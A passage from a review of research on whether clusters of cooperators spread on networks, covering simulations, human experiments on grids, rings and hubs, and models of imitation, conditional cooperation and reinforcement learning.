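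Kleineberg and Helbing tested this by choosing the first cooperators with a probability proportional to k^α, where k is a player's number of neighbours. When α is 0 the choice is random, and when α is 1 a player with 60 neighbours is ten times as likely to be chosen as one with six. The more strongly they favoured players with many neighbours, the fewer initial cooperators they needed.

Hubs can also spread cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma if the game is mild enough. In *Influence of initial distributions on robust cooperation in evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma*, Chen, Fu and Wang simulated 3,000 players on Barabási–Albert networks with S = P = 0 and the Fermi rule. Even a small number of cooperators led to a high level of cooperation if they began on the best-connected sites. When defectors held those sites and made up more than half the population, cooperators always died out. Because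 S is zero, this game is easier for cooperators than Kleineberg's, where hubs could win only on sufficiently uneven networks.

In one model, a few well-placed cooperators can spread cooperation through most of a network when players can copy their neighbours' payoffs as well as their strategies. Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments*, gave each of 2,500 players a randomly chosen game: a prisoner's dilemma, a snowdrift game, a stag hunt, or a harmony game, where cooperating is always better. When players reconsidered their game in a tenth of their updates, three cooperators on the largest hubs were enough to produce about 2,000 cooperators.

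But conditions in this population already allowed cooperation. When everyone could meet everyone and games never changed, about half the players ended up cooperating whatever the starting share. The three hubs were also very large on the most uneven networks, with around 150 neighbours each when the exponent was 2.5, compared with about 20 when it was 3.5. When cooperators started on the hubs and players reconsidered their game at every update, cooperation fell as the networks became less uneven.

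A hub is not always the best place for a single cooperator. *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks* (2026) examines 31 small networks of six players, each starting with one cooperator. Cooperation needed a somewhat higher ratio of benefit to cost when that cooperator had many neighbours. One possible reason is that a lone cooperator gives something up for each neighbour and gets nothing back. Cooperators on several linked hubs, as in the simulation by Chen, Fu and Wang, can support one another from the first round.

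### How far the result reaches

Kleineberg and Helbing tested the forwarding game only in simulations. The links came from real Internet data, but simulated players decided whether to forward messages, and the organisations that run those networks might decide very differently. The simulated messages also went between random pairs of players. If most messages went to similar players nearby, as they may in a social network, a small cluster could deliver more of its own messages and might need fewer members to grow.

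The thresholds also come from a single copying rule, the Fermi rule with K = 1, and other rules can give very different results in coordination games. Roca and colleagues found that in stag hunts on an eight-neighbour grid, the starting share of cooperators affected the outcome under payoff-proportional copying. Under best-neighbour imitation, the starting share made no difference over a wide range, because a random start nearly always contained small clusters that could grow. The amount of chance in copying also matters. Cardillo and Masuda calculated that in a very large population playing a stag hunt, the share of zealots needed for full cooperation fell from about 40 percent to about 8 percent when payoffs had much less influence on copying.

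Cooperation is easier in this game than in a prisoner's dilemma because the game's designers chose to share the value of each delivery with those who forward the message. Without that payment, forwarding would only cost money, and nobody would have a reason to do it. Kleineberg and Helbing suggest that a suitable cryptocurrency could distribute the shares, but such a system would have to record who forwarded each message and would need money to pay them.

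*Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks* (2017) proves that incentives can steer a network of imitators to a chosen strategy if every player earns most when its neighbours use the same strategy. The forwarding game doesn't meet that condition, because a defector earns more when its neighbours cooperate and deliver its messages. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee a takeover here. In Kleineberg and Helbing's simulations, the same payments could end in near-full cooperation or in collapse.

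## Do clusters of cooperators grow when people play?

The takeovers described so far all happened in computer simulations. Researchers have also had people play on grids and networks, where they chose whether to cooperate or defect and were paid according to the points they earned. Nobody told these players to imitate a successful neighbour, so the experiments test whether clusters of cooperators grow without that instruction.

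Cooperation can decay, hold steady or spread, and a takeover could start only if it spreads. To see how the network affects cooperation, experimenters usually compare it with a game in which everyone gets new neighbours every round. In that game, clusters cannot last and players cannot repay neighbours for how they played.

### 169 people on a grid

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) copied Nowak and May's model as closely as they could with people. They placed 169 volunteers on a 13×13 grid with opposite edges joined, and each person played with their eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and nobody earned anything from a defector. The instructions called the two actions blue and yellow. After each round, players saw what their neighbours had done and earned.

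Under best-neighbour imitation, a 3×3 block of cooperators would grow in every direction at these payoffs, which become R = 1, T = 1.43 and S = P = 0 when divided by 7. The cooperator in the middle of a side would earn 35 cents and the defector facing it 30. When Grujić and colleagues simulated this rule on a grid of the same size, cooperation either died out or reached nearly everyone, depending on the starting conditions.

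Neither happened with people. More than half of them cooperated at first, but the share fell for about 25 rounds and then levelled off at around 20 percent. After these 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, the same people played 60 rounds with neighbours who changed every round, and cooperation stayed at about 20 percent. In a last phase of 58 rounds with fixed neighbours, cooperation started at 32 percent and fell again. Fixed neighbours seem to have encouraged people to try cooperating, since both fixed phases began above 20 percent, but the effect wore off.

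That experiment had a single group of people. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed an experiment in which 400 people played in 15 groups on a fixed grid and 10 groups with changing neighbours. The fixed grid did not promote cooperation in this experiment either.

### Over a thousand pupils, with and without hubs

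Simulations had given more reason to expect cooperation on uneven networks than on grids. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on both. On 20 December 2011, 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18, in 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón, played over the internet at the same time. Of these, 625 played on a 25×25 grid with four neighbours each, and the other 604 played on an uneven network where they had between 2 and 16 neighbours. The payoffs were again 7, 10 and 0, this time in an experimental currency.

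Cooperation fell in almost the same way on both networks during the 51 rounds in which pupils kept the same neighbours. About 60 percent of pupils cooperated at first, but the share soon dropped to about 40 percent and then more slowly to around 30 percent. In the next 59 rounds, pupils had the same number of neighbours but got new ones each round, and cooperation was low from the start. On the uneven network, pupils with many neighbours did not cooperate significantly more or less often than pupils with few.

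Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues conclude that a network of contacts has little influence on whether people cooperate. Their evidence is stronger for the grid than for the uneven network. The screen showed each neighbour's payoff per link instead of the total, to keep pupils from guessing how many neighbours others had. The pupils therefore could not see the high total that makes others imitate a hub in the simulations. There were also few hubs, and the largest had only 16 neighbours.

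Even on the grid, cooperators die out in simulations with four neighbours, T = 1.43 and the Fermi rule at K = 0.4. The decay of cooperation among human players is therefore evidence against models that assume best-neighbour imitation, but it fits some models in which players copy neighbours probabilistically.

### Does one generous player start a chain?

For cooperation to take over a network, cooperators must influence their neighbours, and those neighbours must then influence others. Suri and Watts (2011) tested this in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, using computer-controlled players whose behaviour they could fix.

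They ran 113 experiments online, most of them on networks of 24 people with five neighbours each. In each of 10 rounds, everyone received 10 points and decided how many to contribute. The program multiplied each contribution and divided it equally among the contributor and their five neighbours, so the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each person earned the most by keeping all their own points.

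The first 23 network experiments involved only people and used five kinds of network. These ranged from four separate groups of six, each with all its members linked to one another, to a random network in which few neighbours were linked to each other. Contributions declined over the 10 rounds on all five, and the differences between the networks were not significant.

In another 30 experiments, four of the 24 players were computers that contributed either everything or nothing in every round. Nearly every person had exactly one computer player as a neighbour. People gave more when the computers gave everything and less when the computers gave nothing. The effect was no larger on networks with many triangles. Linked players behaved more alike, but this favoured low contributions as much as high ones.

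Suri and Watts tested for a chain most directly in 20 further experiments, in which they placed four fully cooperative planted players in two adjacent pairs. Some people had two planted neighbours, and others had none but were two steps from a planted player. Those with two gave more than those with none, but less than people with one had given in the earlier experiments. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity nearby tempts people to keep their own points. Defectors with more cooperating neighbours are also harder to convert in the grid models.

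People two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given when no computers played. So cooperation did not spread beyond the direct neighbours, at least within 10 rounds.

Bond (2019) reports longer chains in *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, which analysed a set of laboratory games as a network and found that cooperation passed from person to person in all of them. Cooperation reached further and lasted for more rounds when players could punish each other cheaply and severely. But Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that selfishness was also contagious, even when people could change partners. If both behaviours are contagious, influence between neighbours won't necessarily raise the overall level of cooperation.

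### A ring where cooperation held steady

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that earlier experiments had used the wrong combinations of payoffs and numbers of neighbours. They used the b/c > k rule for death-birth updating as a guide to the right ones.

The players sat on a virtual ring, each linked to the nearest one, two or three people on either side, so each had two, four or six neighbours. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points, so b/c was 2, 4 or 6. Each player chose one action for all neighbours, then saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

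In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. In seven sessions the positions were fixed, and in six the computer reshuffled them every round. Cooperation held steady at a high level on the fixed ring but declined in the reshuffled groups.

The second experiment took place online, with 1,163 people in 48 sessions of about 24. It lasted 15 rounds and covered all nine combinations of b/c and k, the number of neighbours. Where b/c was greater than k, cooperation shifted a little at first and then held steady. Where b/c was k or less, cooperation kept falling. It also fell in reshuffled groups with b/c above k, so a high b/c alone wasn't enough to sustain it.

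The cooperators on the favourable rings formed clusters. Rand and colleagues measured clustering as the average share of cooperators among cooperators' neighbours minus the average share among defectors' neighbours. If four people in a row cooperate on a ring of eight, where each person has two neighbours, the shares are 75 and 25 percent, so the measure is 0.5. It is close to zero when cooperators are scattered at random. In the experiment it quickly rose above zero when b/c was greater than k, but not otherwise.

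The payoffs may explain why clusters can hold steady without spreading. With two neighbours and b/c = 6, the cooperator at the end of a cluster earns 60 − 20 = 40, while the defector next to it earns 60. Under best-neighbour imitation, that defector would not switch. The end cooperator wouldn't switch either, because the cooperator behind it earns 100. The cluster would therefore neither grow nor shrink.

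With four neighbours and b/c = 6, however, the defector at the border can also see a cooperator one place further inside. That cooperator earns 3 × 60 − 40 = 140 and the defector earns 120, so the cluster would grow by one player at each end per round. Death-birth updating also favours growth in all the combinations where b/c exceeds k, because under that rule a player ignores its own payoff when it picks whom to copy. Across these combinations, Rand and colleagues found no significant upward or downward trend in the second half of the game. People kept clusters going but did not extend them across the ring.

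### Why earlier networks might have failed

For games that don't divide neatly into a cost and a benefit, Rand and colleagues replace b/c with

(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S)

With payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0, the ratio is 17/3, or about 5.67. They applied it to earlier experiments and found that in most of them it was below the number of neighbours.

| Experiment | Ratio | Neighbours | Cooperation on the fixed network |
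|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | Decayed |
| Grujić and colleagues | 5.67 | 8 | Decayed |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 5.67 | 4 | Decayed |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, uneven network | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | Decayed |
| Rand and colleagues, ratio above k | 4 or 6 | 2 or 4 | Held steady |
| Rand and colleagues, ratio not above k | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | Decayed |

The pupils in Aragón are the exception, since cooperation decayed even though both of their networks met the condition. Rand and colleagues point out that each network ran only once, so the 1,229 pupils provide only two independent observations. They also suspect that teenagers experimented more than adults would. Frequent switches from cooperation to defection break up clusters, and in Rand and colleagues' own data, a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperated switched 5.1 percent of the time where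 b/c exceeded k and 14.1 percent of the time elsewhere.

That explanation may be right, but it was proposed after the fact, and the condition has not passed a test on a large network. It is also unclear how much of the success on the ring came from clusters. Reshuffling prevents clusters from forming, but it also prevents people from rewarding or punishing the same neighbour later. Rand and colleagues reply that people on the unfavourable rings had fixed neighbours too and still stopped cooperating. But rewarding a neighbour is also easier when a person has only two neighbours and each gives a lot.

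Later experiments also found that small fixed neighbourhoods can help cooperation. Li, Jusup and colleagues (2018), in *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*, found that fixed networks stabilised cooperation, more so when people had fewer neighbours. Hokkaido University's *Is punishment as effective as we think?* reports that over 50 rounds, defectors prevailed when opponents changed every round, while a cooperative cluster survived when opponents stayed the same. In Hauser et al. (2016), groups averaging 39 people played a public goods game together, and after each round everyone also played a prisoner's dilemma with their two nearest neighbours on a ring. The games with neighbours helped maintain cooperation in the whole group. In these experiments too, the benefit was that cooperation did not decline.

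A repeat of the ring experiment with language models as players did not reproduce the human result. Han, Battu and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as humans would and ran each setting five times with groups of 8 or 25. In groups of eight with two neighbours and b/c = 6, GPT-4 cooperated more when its neighbours changed every round than when the ring was fixed. GPT-3.5's cooperation on the ring went up and down every other round and never stabilised. In the larger groups, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the payoffs and number of neighbours. GPT-4 responded to both, and cooperated a lot when it had two neighbours and b/c was high. Both models are several generations old, so newer ones may play differently.

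### Players who could walk away

In Helbing and Yu's simulations, cooperators did best when they could move. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) also let people move, on a smaller scale, in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*. In each of four sessions, 20 students started in random cells of an 8×8 grid with joined edges, leaving more than two thirds of it empty. Each session had two games, each with a new random start.

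Each round, players chose whether to cooperate and then whether to step into an empty cell next to their own. If several wanted the same cell, the computer picked one of them at random. They then played with everyone in the eight cells around them, with payoffs T = 8, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0. They could see where their neighbours were and what they had done, but nothing farther away.

Cooperation began at about 40 percent and settled at around 20 percent. Clusters formed when a few people who happened to be close together cooperated at the same time, but they did not spread. In one typical game, a cluster appeared after round 25 and had dissolved by round 39. In most sessions, Antonioni and colleagues saw cooperators at the border put up with defectors for a few rounds and then either defect or move away, so the cluster shrank until it disappeared.

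A border cooperator with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours earns 12 points, but it would earn 20 by defecting if its neighbours' choices stayed the same. Under best-neighbour imitation, it could keep cooperating by copying a higher-earning cooperator further inside the cluster. The students couldn't compare earnings this way, because the screen did not show what their neighbours had earned. For the same reason, a border defector could not learn that cooperators were earning more.

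The payoffs were not especially unfavourable to cooperators. Dividing by 6 gives T = 1.33, R = 1, P = 0.33 and S = 0, which is close to the games in which Helbing and Yu found that moving helped cooperators most. But Helbing and Yu's players could move up to five sites, test every empty site in advance and copy the best neighbour. The students could do none of these things. The experiment shows that being able to move is not enough by itself, but it doesn't test Helbing and Yu's full mechanism.

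Moving was also a clumsy way to avoid defectors, because a student who stepped away from one usually left some cooperators behind as well. With S = 0, a defecting neighbour gave them the same points as an empty cell, while they lost 6 points a round for each cooperator they left. Students moved most when they had about as many cooperating as defecting neighbours, and cooperators moved slightly more than defectors. Antonioni and colleagues suggest that some cooperators moved out of spite, to stop others from benefiting. By the end, only 10 to 20 percent of players moved in each round.

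People who gathered had more neighbours, about four on average compared with 2.4 at the start. In the formula of Rand and colleagues, the game has a ratio of 12/4 = 3, which is above the initial number of neighbours but below the later one, so gathering may have made cooperation harder to sustain. The formula is only a rough guide here because it applies to fixed networks.

Antonioni and colleagues contrast their result with experiments in which people could cut individual links. In one such experiment, *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011), cooperation stayed high when people could often change their connections, because they dropped defectors and linked to cooperators, but it failed when they could do so only rarely. Antonioni and colleagues conclude that clusters help only if people have complete control over whom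 they play with. However, they did not run a version of their game without movement, and instead compared their results with earlier experiments on full grids.

### Fairness that spread from the hubs

One recent experiment did produce spreading, but in a different game. For *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) recruited 384 students to play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything.

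Each group of 48 had 24 proposers and 24 responders, who played 30 rounds with changing partners and then 30 rounds on a fixed network. Each proposer made one offer to all their neighbours, and each responder set one minimum offer for all of theirs. After the first 30 rounds, Han and colleagues identified the six responders who had demanded the most and called them leaders.

In the second stage, each proposer had four responders as neighbours. Some groups played on an even network, where each responder also had four neighbours. Others played on an uneven one, where six responders had seven neighbours and the other 18 had three. Han and colleagues put the leaders either on these six hubs or on six of the less connected positions. Offers were highest when the leaders held the hubs, averaging 47.9 points in the last ten rounds.

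The leaders' position mattered because it changed how many leaders each proposer had as neighbours. In the first stage, the lowest offer that leaders accepted averaged about 40 points, compared with about 20 for other responders. If one of a proposer's four neighbours is a leader, an offer of 20 earns 80 from each of the other three, or 240 in total. An offer of 40 earns 60 from each of the four, which is also 240. With two leaders, the low offer earns 160 and the high one still earns 240. Proposers had 1.75 leaders as neighbours on average when leaders held the hubs, but only 1 on the even network and 0.75 when leaders held the less connected positions.

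The effect also reached people who had no link to a leader. Once a proposer had raised their offer to satisfy a leader, that proposer's other responders could demand more without losing the deal, and they gradually did. In the example Han and colleagues describe in detail, offers rose over about 15 rounds, the other responders raised their minimums soon afterwards, and the neighbourhood agreed on nearly equal shares by the end. Leaders therefore influenced people two steps away in the network, an effect Suri and Watts had looked for and not found.

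The size of the advantage from hubs is less certain. Each treatment had only two groups. In an additional treatment, people began on a fixed, even network, and their offers already averaged 46.9 points in the last ten rounds of that stage. Average offers rose to 49.5 after the leaders moved to the hubs, but the players also had 30 more rounds of experience by then.

The ultimatum game also lets a responder reject an unfair offer, which leaves the proposer with nothing, so the proposer earns more by being fair. In a prisoner's dilemma on a network, a cooperator can respond to defectors only by ceasing to cooperate, which hurts its cooperating neighbours just as much. Han and colleagues suggest that punishment could play the same role in a prisoner's dilemma as rejection does in the ultimatum game. Bond's results support this when punishers lose little and those they punish lose a lot. But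 in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the option to punish reduced clustering and earnings and weakened the benefit of a fixed network.

### Small groups, short games and low pay

Most of these groups were too small to show a takeover like those in the simulations. In the laboratory sessions of Rand and colleagues, a cluster of four people filled half the ring. When simulated players copied by chance, Fu and colleagues found that clusters near the extinction threshold had about 60 members on average. No session run by Suri and Watts, Rand and colleagues, or Antonioni and colleagues had that many players in total. The grids of 169 and 625 people gave clusters more room to grow, but cooperation declined there too.

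Short games mainly weaken the evidence that cooperation holds steady. Fifteen rounds online are too few to show that it does, and the 50-round version used groups of only about eight. The decline in the larger experiments is harder to dismiss as temporary. Simulated populations often lose cooperators at first and recover later, but in Kleineberg and Helbing's forwarding game the first phase usually took about 25 rounds. On Grujić and colleagues' grid, cooperation levelled off and then stayed low for another 20 rounds, and among the pupils it was still falling after 50.

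The games were also long enough for a first cluster to appear. In Rand and colleagues' online experiment, defectors surrounded by defectors tried cooperating about 16 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent in the Helbing and Yu simulation with the longest wait for a first cluster. If people in other experiments were nearly as willing to try cooperating, clusters should form within a few rounds. In Antonioni and colleagues' sessions, clusters did form quickly but then failed to grow.

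Low pay seems to matter least. Suri and Watts found similar contributions whether they paid one cent or half a cent per point, and their online groups of four behaved much like groups in an earlier laboratory study. Rand and colleagues saw the same pattern among students who earned an average of $11.92 from the game and online workers who earned $0.93. All these sums are small, and people might tolerate defectors for more or less time if a month's income were at stake.

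None of these experiments started with a compact block of committed cooperators among defectors, the setup used in the models to test whether the border between them advances. Suri and Watts came closest, but they placed their cooperators in pairs, so each had at least four neighbours who were free to keep their points.

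## Do people copy their more successful neighbours?

A cluster of cooperators can grow by imitation only if defectors at its border see a cooperator who earns more than they do and copy that cooperator. The grid experiments recorded every choice and payoff, so researchers could check how often people did this.

### Most choices fit imitation, but so would random ones

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues analysed an experiment with 400 students that Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues had run for *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010). Groups of 16 played 25 rounds on a 4×4 grid with joined edges, so each player had four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each, and two defectors earned 10 cents each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 40 cents and the cooperator earned nothing. After each round, players saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

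The groups with fixed neighbours made 5,760 choices after the first round. At first, 62 percent of choices fitted best-neighbour imitation. The share that didn't fit shrank by about 4 percent per round, so roughly 85 percent of choices fitted by the end.

This is weaker evidence for imitation than it looks, because defectors were almost always the highest earners in a neighbourhood, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, seemed to be copying the best neighbour. In their 2012 reanalysis, Grujić and colleagues found that about 75 percent of all choices fitted the rule of copying the best neighbour, almost the same as the share of choices that were defections.

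To find out how many choices would fit the rule by chance, the researchers kept each player's sequence of choices but moved the players to random positions on the grid, repeating this 10,000 times. Nearly as many choices fitted the rule on the shuffled grids as on the real ones, even though players couldn't have copied neighbours they never had. With fixed neighbours, chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed only about once in a thousand times, so a little copying may have taken place.

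In *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014), Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran the same kind of test on three experiments: the students' fixed grids, the grid of 169 people in Madrid and the grid of 625 pupils in Aragón. Between 63 and 76 percent of choices fitted best-neighbour imitation, but shuffling the players gave similar percentages. They found no evidence of more copying than chance would produce, although their test can't strictly rule it out.

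### Defectors rarely had a richer cooperator to copy

Traulsen and colleagues also counted how often the students chose in each situation. Defectors with at least one cooperating neighbour made 2,791 choices, but their cooperating neighbours had typically earned less than they had. Cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated, like players inside a thick cluster, made only 45 of the 5,760 choices.

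Even then, 28 percent of those cooperators defected in the next round. Defectors whose neighbours all defected switched to cooperation 25 percent of the time, although they had no cooperator to copy. New cooperators kept appearing, but clusters lost members too quickly to last.

Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who either copied their best neighbour or chose at random, and reproduced the decline in the students' cooperation. To fit the data, about 76 percent of choices had to be random at first and about 30 percent at the end. Half of these random choices match by chance what copying would have produced, so the share of choices consistent with imitation is much higher than the share of actual copying in the model. With this much randomness, the level of cooperation was almost the same whether neighbours were fixed or changing.

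### Responding to what neighbours do

Many people cooperate more when more of their neighbours cooperated in the last round. This behaviour, called conditional cooperation, requires no knowledge of what anyone earned. In a 2010 experiment in Madrid, Grujić and colleagues found a variant they called moody conditional cooperation, because a player's response also depends on their own last move.

In the 2012 reanalysis of the 400 students, Grujić and colleagues described the pattern with two straight lines. If f is the share of a player's neighbours who cooperated in the last round, the probability of cooperating in the next one is

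after cooperating: 0.20 + 0.35·f

after defecting: 0.22 − 0.08·f

Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again when surrounded by cooperators, but those who had just defected were, if anything, slightly less likely to cooperate in that situation.

All three grid experiments in the 2014 comparison showed this pattern. When Grujić and colleagues shuffled the players' positions and left out the first two rounds, the response to neighbours disappeared, as expected if people were reacting to their actual neighbours. Eke Rubini, Grujić and Cabrales found that people's own last move also mattered off the grid, in groups of two to five, while earlier rounds had no significant effect. In pairs, unlike in larger groups, cooperation first fell and then rose above 80 percent.

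Probabilistic imitation is harder to tell apart from conditional cooperation, because payoffs depend on how many neighbours cooperate. In the students' game, a cooperator earns 30 cents with one cooperating neighbour and 90 cents with three. The cooperator earning 30 cents is more likely to see a richer defector, but also has more defecting neighbours to react to. If that player then defects, the reason could be imitation or conditional cooperation.

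Grujić and colleagues separated the effect of neighbours' actions from that of their earnings by comparing only students with the same number of cooperating neighbours. Within each group, the payoff difference had no visible effect on whether a student switched. They then simulated players who followed moody conditional cooperation and ignored payoffs. These players also seemed to copy richer neighbours more often, much as real people did. Simulated players who used the Fermi rule did not reproduce moody conditional cooperation. The evidence therefore favours the view that people respond to their neighbours' actions rather than their earnings.

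### What a border player would do under each rule

Suppose cooperators fill two neighbouring rows of the students' grid and defectors fill the other two. Each cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 90 cents. Each defector has one cooperating neighbour and earns 70 cents, so every defector sees a cooperator earning more.

The table compares best-neighbour imitation with two descriptions of the students' behaviour, the pair of lines above and the pair of curves that Traulsen and colleagues fitted to the students' switches. The curves are based on how much more or less the best neighbour with the opposite strategy had earned.

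| Rule | Border defector cooperates next | Border cooperator cooperates again | Expected cooperators next round, from 8 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-neighbour imitation | 100% | 100% | 16 |
| Curves based on payoff differences | 36% | 51% | 7 |
| Moody conditional cooperation | 20% | 46% | 5 |

If everyone copied their most successful neighbour, everyone would cooperate after one round. Under either description of the students' behaviour, the number of cooperators would instead fall, even though cooperators earn more than the defectors they face.

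The border defector has a good reason not to copy. If it alone switches, it still has only one cooperating neighbour, so its earnings drop from 70 cents to 30. It would earn 90 only if the rest of its row switched too. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* argues more generally that copying a richer neighbour is not rational when that neighbour's neighbours are different from yours.

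### Hiding what neighbours earn

If people copy successful neighbours, they should behave differently when they can't see what their neighbours earned. *Do people imitate when making decisions* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) tested this with 144 people in nine groups of 16, each group playing 50 rounds on a 4×4 grid. Five groups saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, and four saw only the actions. An earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel found no difference between showing each neighbour's earnings and showing averages for cooperators and defectors, but both versions gave players some information about who was doing well.

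To favour cooperation, Grujić and Lenaerts set the payoffs at T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. The ratio that Rand and colleagues use was therefore 5, higher than the number of neighbours each person had, which was four. Grujić and Lenaerts expected 45 to 60 percent cooperation, but cooperation fell from about 50 percent to about 30 percent within ten rounds in both versions. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators.

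Without a payoff gap, people changed their action about 29 percent of the time, whether earnings were hidden or visible. On the fitted curves, when a neighbour earned ten points more, this rose to about 35 percent with earnings hidden and about 44 percent with earnings visible. Grujić and Lenaerts conclude that people imitate more successful neighbours when they can see who those are, and more strongly when the gap is larger.

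The payoff gap appeared to affect players even when earnings were hidden, so they must have been reacting to something related to it, such as their neighbours' actions. Only the extra nine points or so can come from seeing the earnings, and Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge that some of that may be an emotional reaction to being worse off rather than a decision to copy. They also treated every choice as independent evidence, although people in the same group influence one another. With only nine groups, this makes the difference look more certain than it is.

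Even if the effect is real, it worked against cooperation. In the study's statistical model, people were less likely to cooperate when they could see earnings. I estimate from the fitted values that about 33 percent cooperated midway through the game when earnings were visible, against 40 percent when they were not. Defectors usually earned more, so seeing earnings mostly made defection look better. Making payoffs easier to see is therefore unlikely to help cooperators unless they already have clusters in which they earn more than the defectors around them.

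### Simulated players who behave like the people in the experiments

Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, replaced imitation with the behaviour measured in Madrid. They simulated 10,000 players of three types. Some cooperated 80 percent of the time regardless of what others did, some cooperated 20 percent of the time, and the rest were moody conditional cooperators. They interacted on a square grid, on a random network, on a Barabási–Albert network, or in a population where anyone could meet anyone.

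For every mixture of the three types, the final share of cooperators was the same on all of these. If everyone is a moody conditional cooperator and c is the current share of cooperators, the share in the next round of a well-mixed population is

(0.38 + 0.62·c)·c + (0.15 − 0.10·c)·(1 − c)

The first part counts cooperators who continue to cooperate, and the second counts defectors who switch to cooperation. Cooperation starts at 59 percent, close to its initial level in the Madrid experiment, falls to 48, 38 and 30 percent in the next three rounds, and settles at about 21 percent. The 169 people in the experiment ended at about the same level, but their cooperation declined more slowly and not all of them were conditional cooperators.

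In this model, the network affects how much players earn, but their earnings don't affect what they do next. A cluster of cooperators can therefore earn a lot without its neighbours starting to cooperate. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues add that this applies to people in social dilemmas. In biology, where higher payoffs can mean more offspring, neighbourhoods can still help cooperators.

The model's numbers come from an experiment with one set of payoffs, so the model can't predict how people would respond to other payoffs. It therefore can't explain why cooperation held steady on Rand and colleagues' rings when the benefit was high and neighbours were few.

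Grujić and colleagues (2012) also simulated the rules they had fitted to the 400 students, on the original 4×4 grid and a 100×100 grid. Fixed neighbours gave no advantage under imitation with random choices, a Fermi rule with random choices, or moody conditional cooperation. When they removed the random choices from best-neighbour imitation, cooperation fell at first and then clusters of cooperators expanded on the large grid. This takeover depended on players copying almost all the time.

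Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared seven rules for updating players' strategies on several networks. The network affected the outcome under the four rules that had players copy neighbours according to payoff. It made no difference under the other three, in which players copied a random neighbour regardless of payoff, adjusted towards the best reply, or learned from their own payoffs.

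### Learning from one's own payoffs

Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, reached a different conclusion about learning. Their players know only their own payoffs. Each has a probability p of cooperating and a payoff it regards as good enough, the aspiration A. After each round, it compares its average payoff per neighbour, r, with A:

s = tanh(0.2·(r − A))

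A player becomes more likely to repeat its last action if s is positive and less likely if s is negative. For instance, a cooperator with positive s raises its probability of cooperating from p to p + (1 − p)·s. Players also do the opposite of what they intend 5 percent of the time.

Ezaki and Masuda simulated 100 players on a ring like the one Rand and colleagues used. With two neighbours each and a benefit six times the cost, players cooperated more when their neighbours stayed the same than when they changed every round, and cooperators clustered. Fixed neighbours made little difference when the benefit was only twice the cost, and the advantage of fixed neighbours also shrank as the number of neighbours grew. The model reproduces the pattern in the human experiments even though its players don't copy each other.

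A single round shows how a cluster can last. The table assumes that everyone has p = 0.5 and A = 1, that cooperating costs 1 per neighbour, and that nobody makes mistakes.

| Player on the ring | Benefit 6: payoff | Benefit 6: new p | Benefit 2: payoff | Benefit 2: new p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside a cluster | 5 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Cooperator at the end of a cluster | 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
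| Defector next to a cluster | 3 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Defector between defectors | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

When the benefit is 6, cooperators in the cluster are satisfied and keep cooperating. The defector next to them is satisfied too, so it becomes more likely to keep defecting. The cluster therefore lasts but doesn't grow, which may be why cooperation on the human rings held steady without spreading. When the benefit is 2, the cooperator at the end of the cluster is disappointed, and the cluster gradually shrinks.

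Learning from one's own payoffs also explains why, in moody conditional cooperation, defectors tend to keep defecting even when many of their neighbours cooperate. These defectors earn a lot, so they have little reason to change. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) proposed this mechanism in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*. In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) tested it against people's choices in repeated group games and concluded that it accounts for them.

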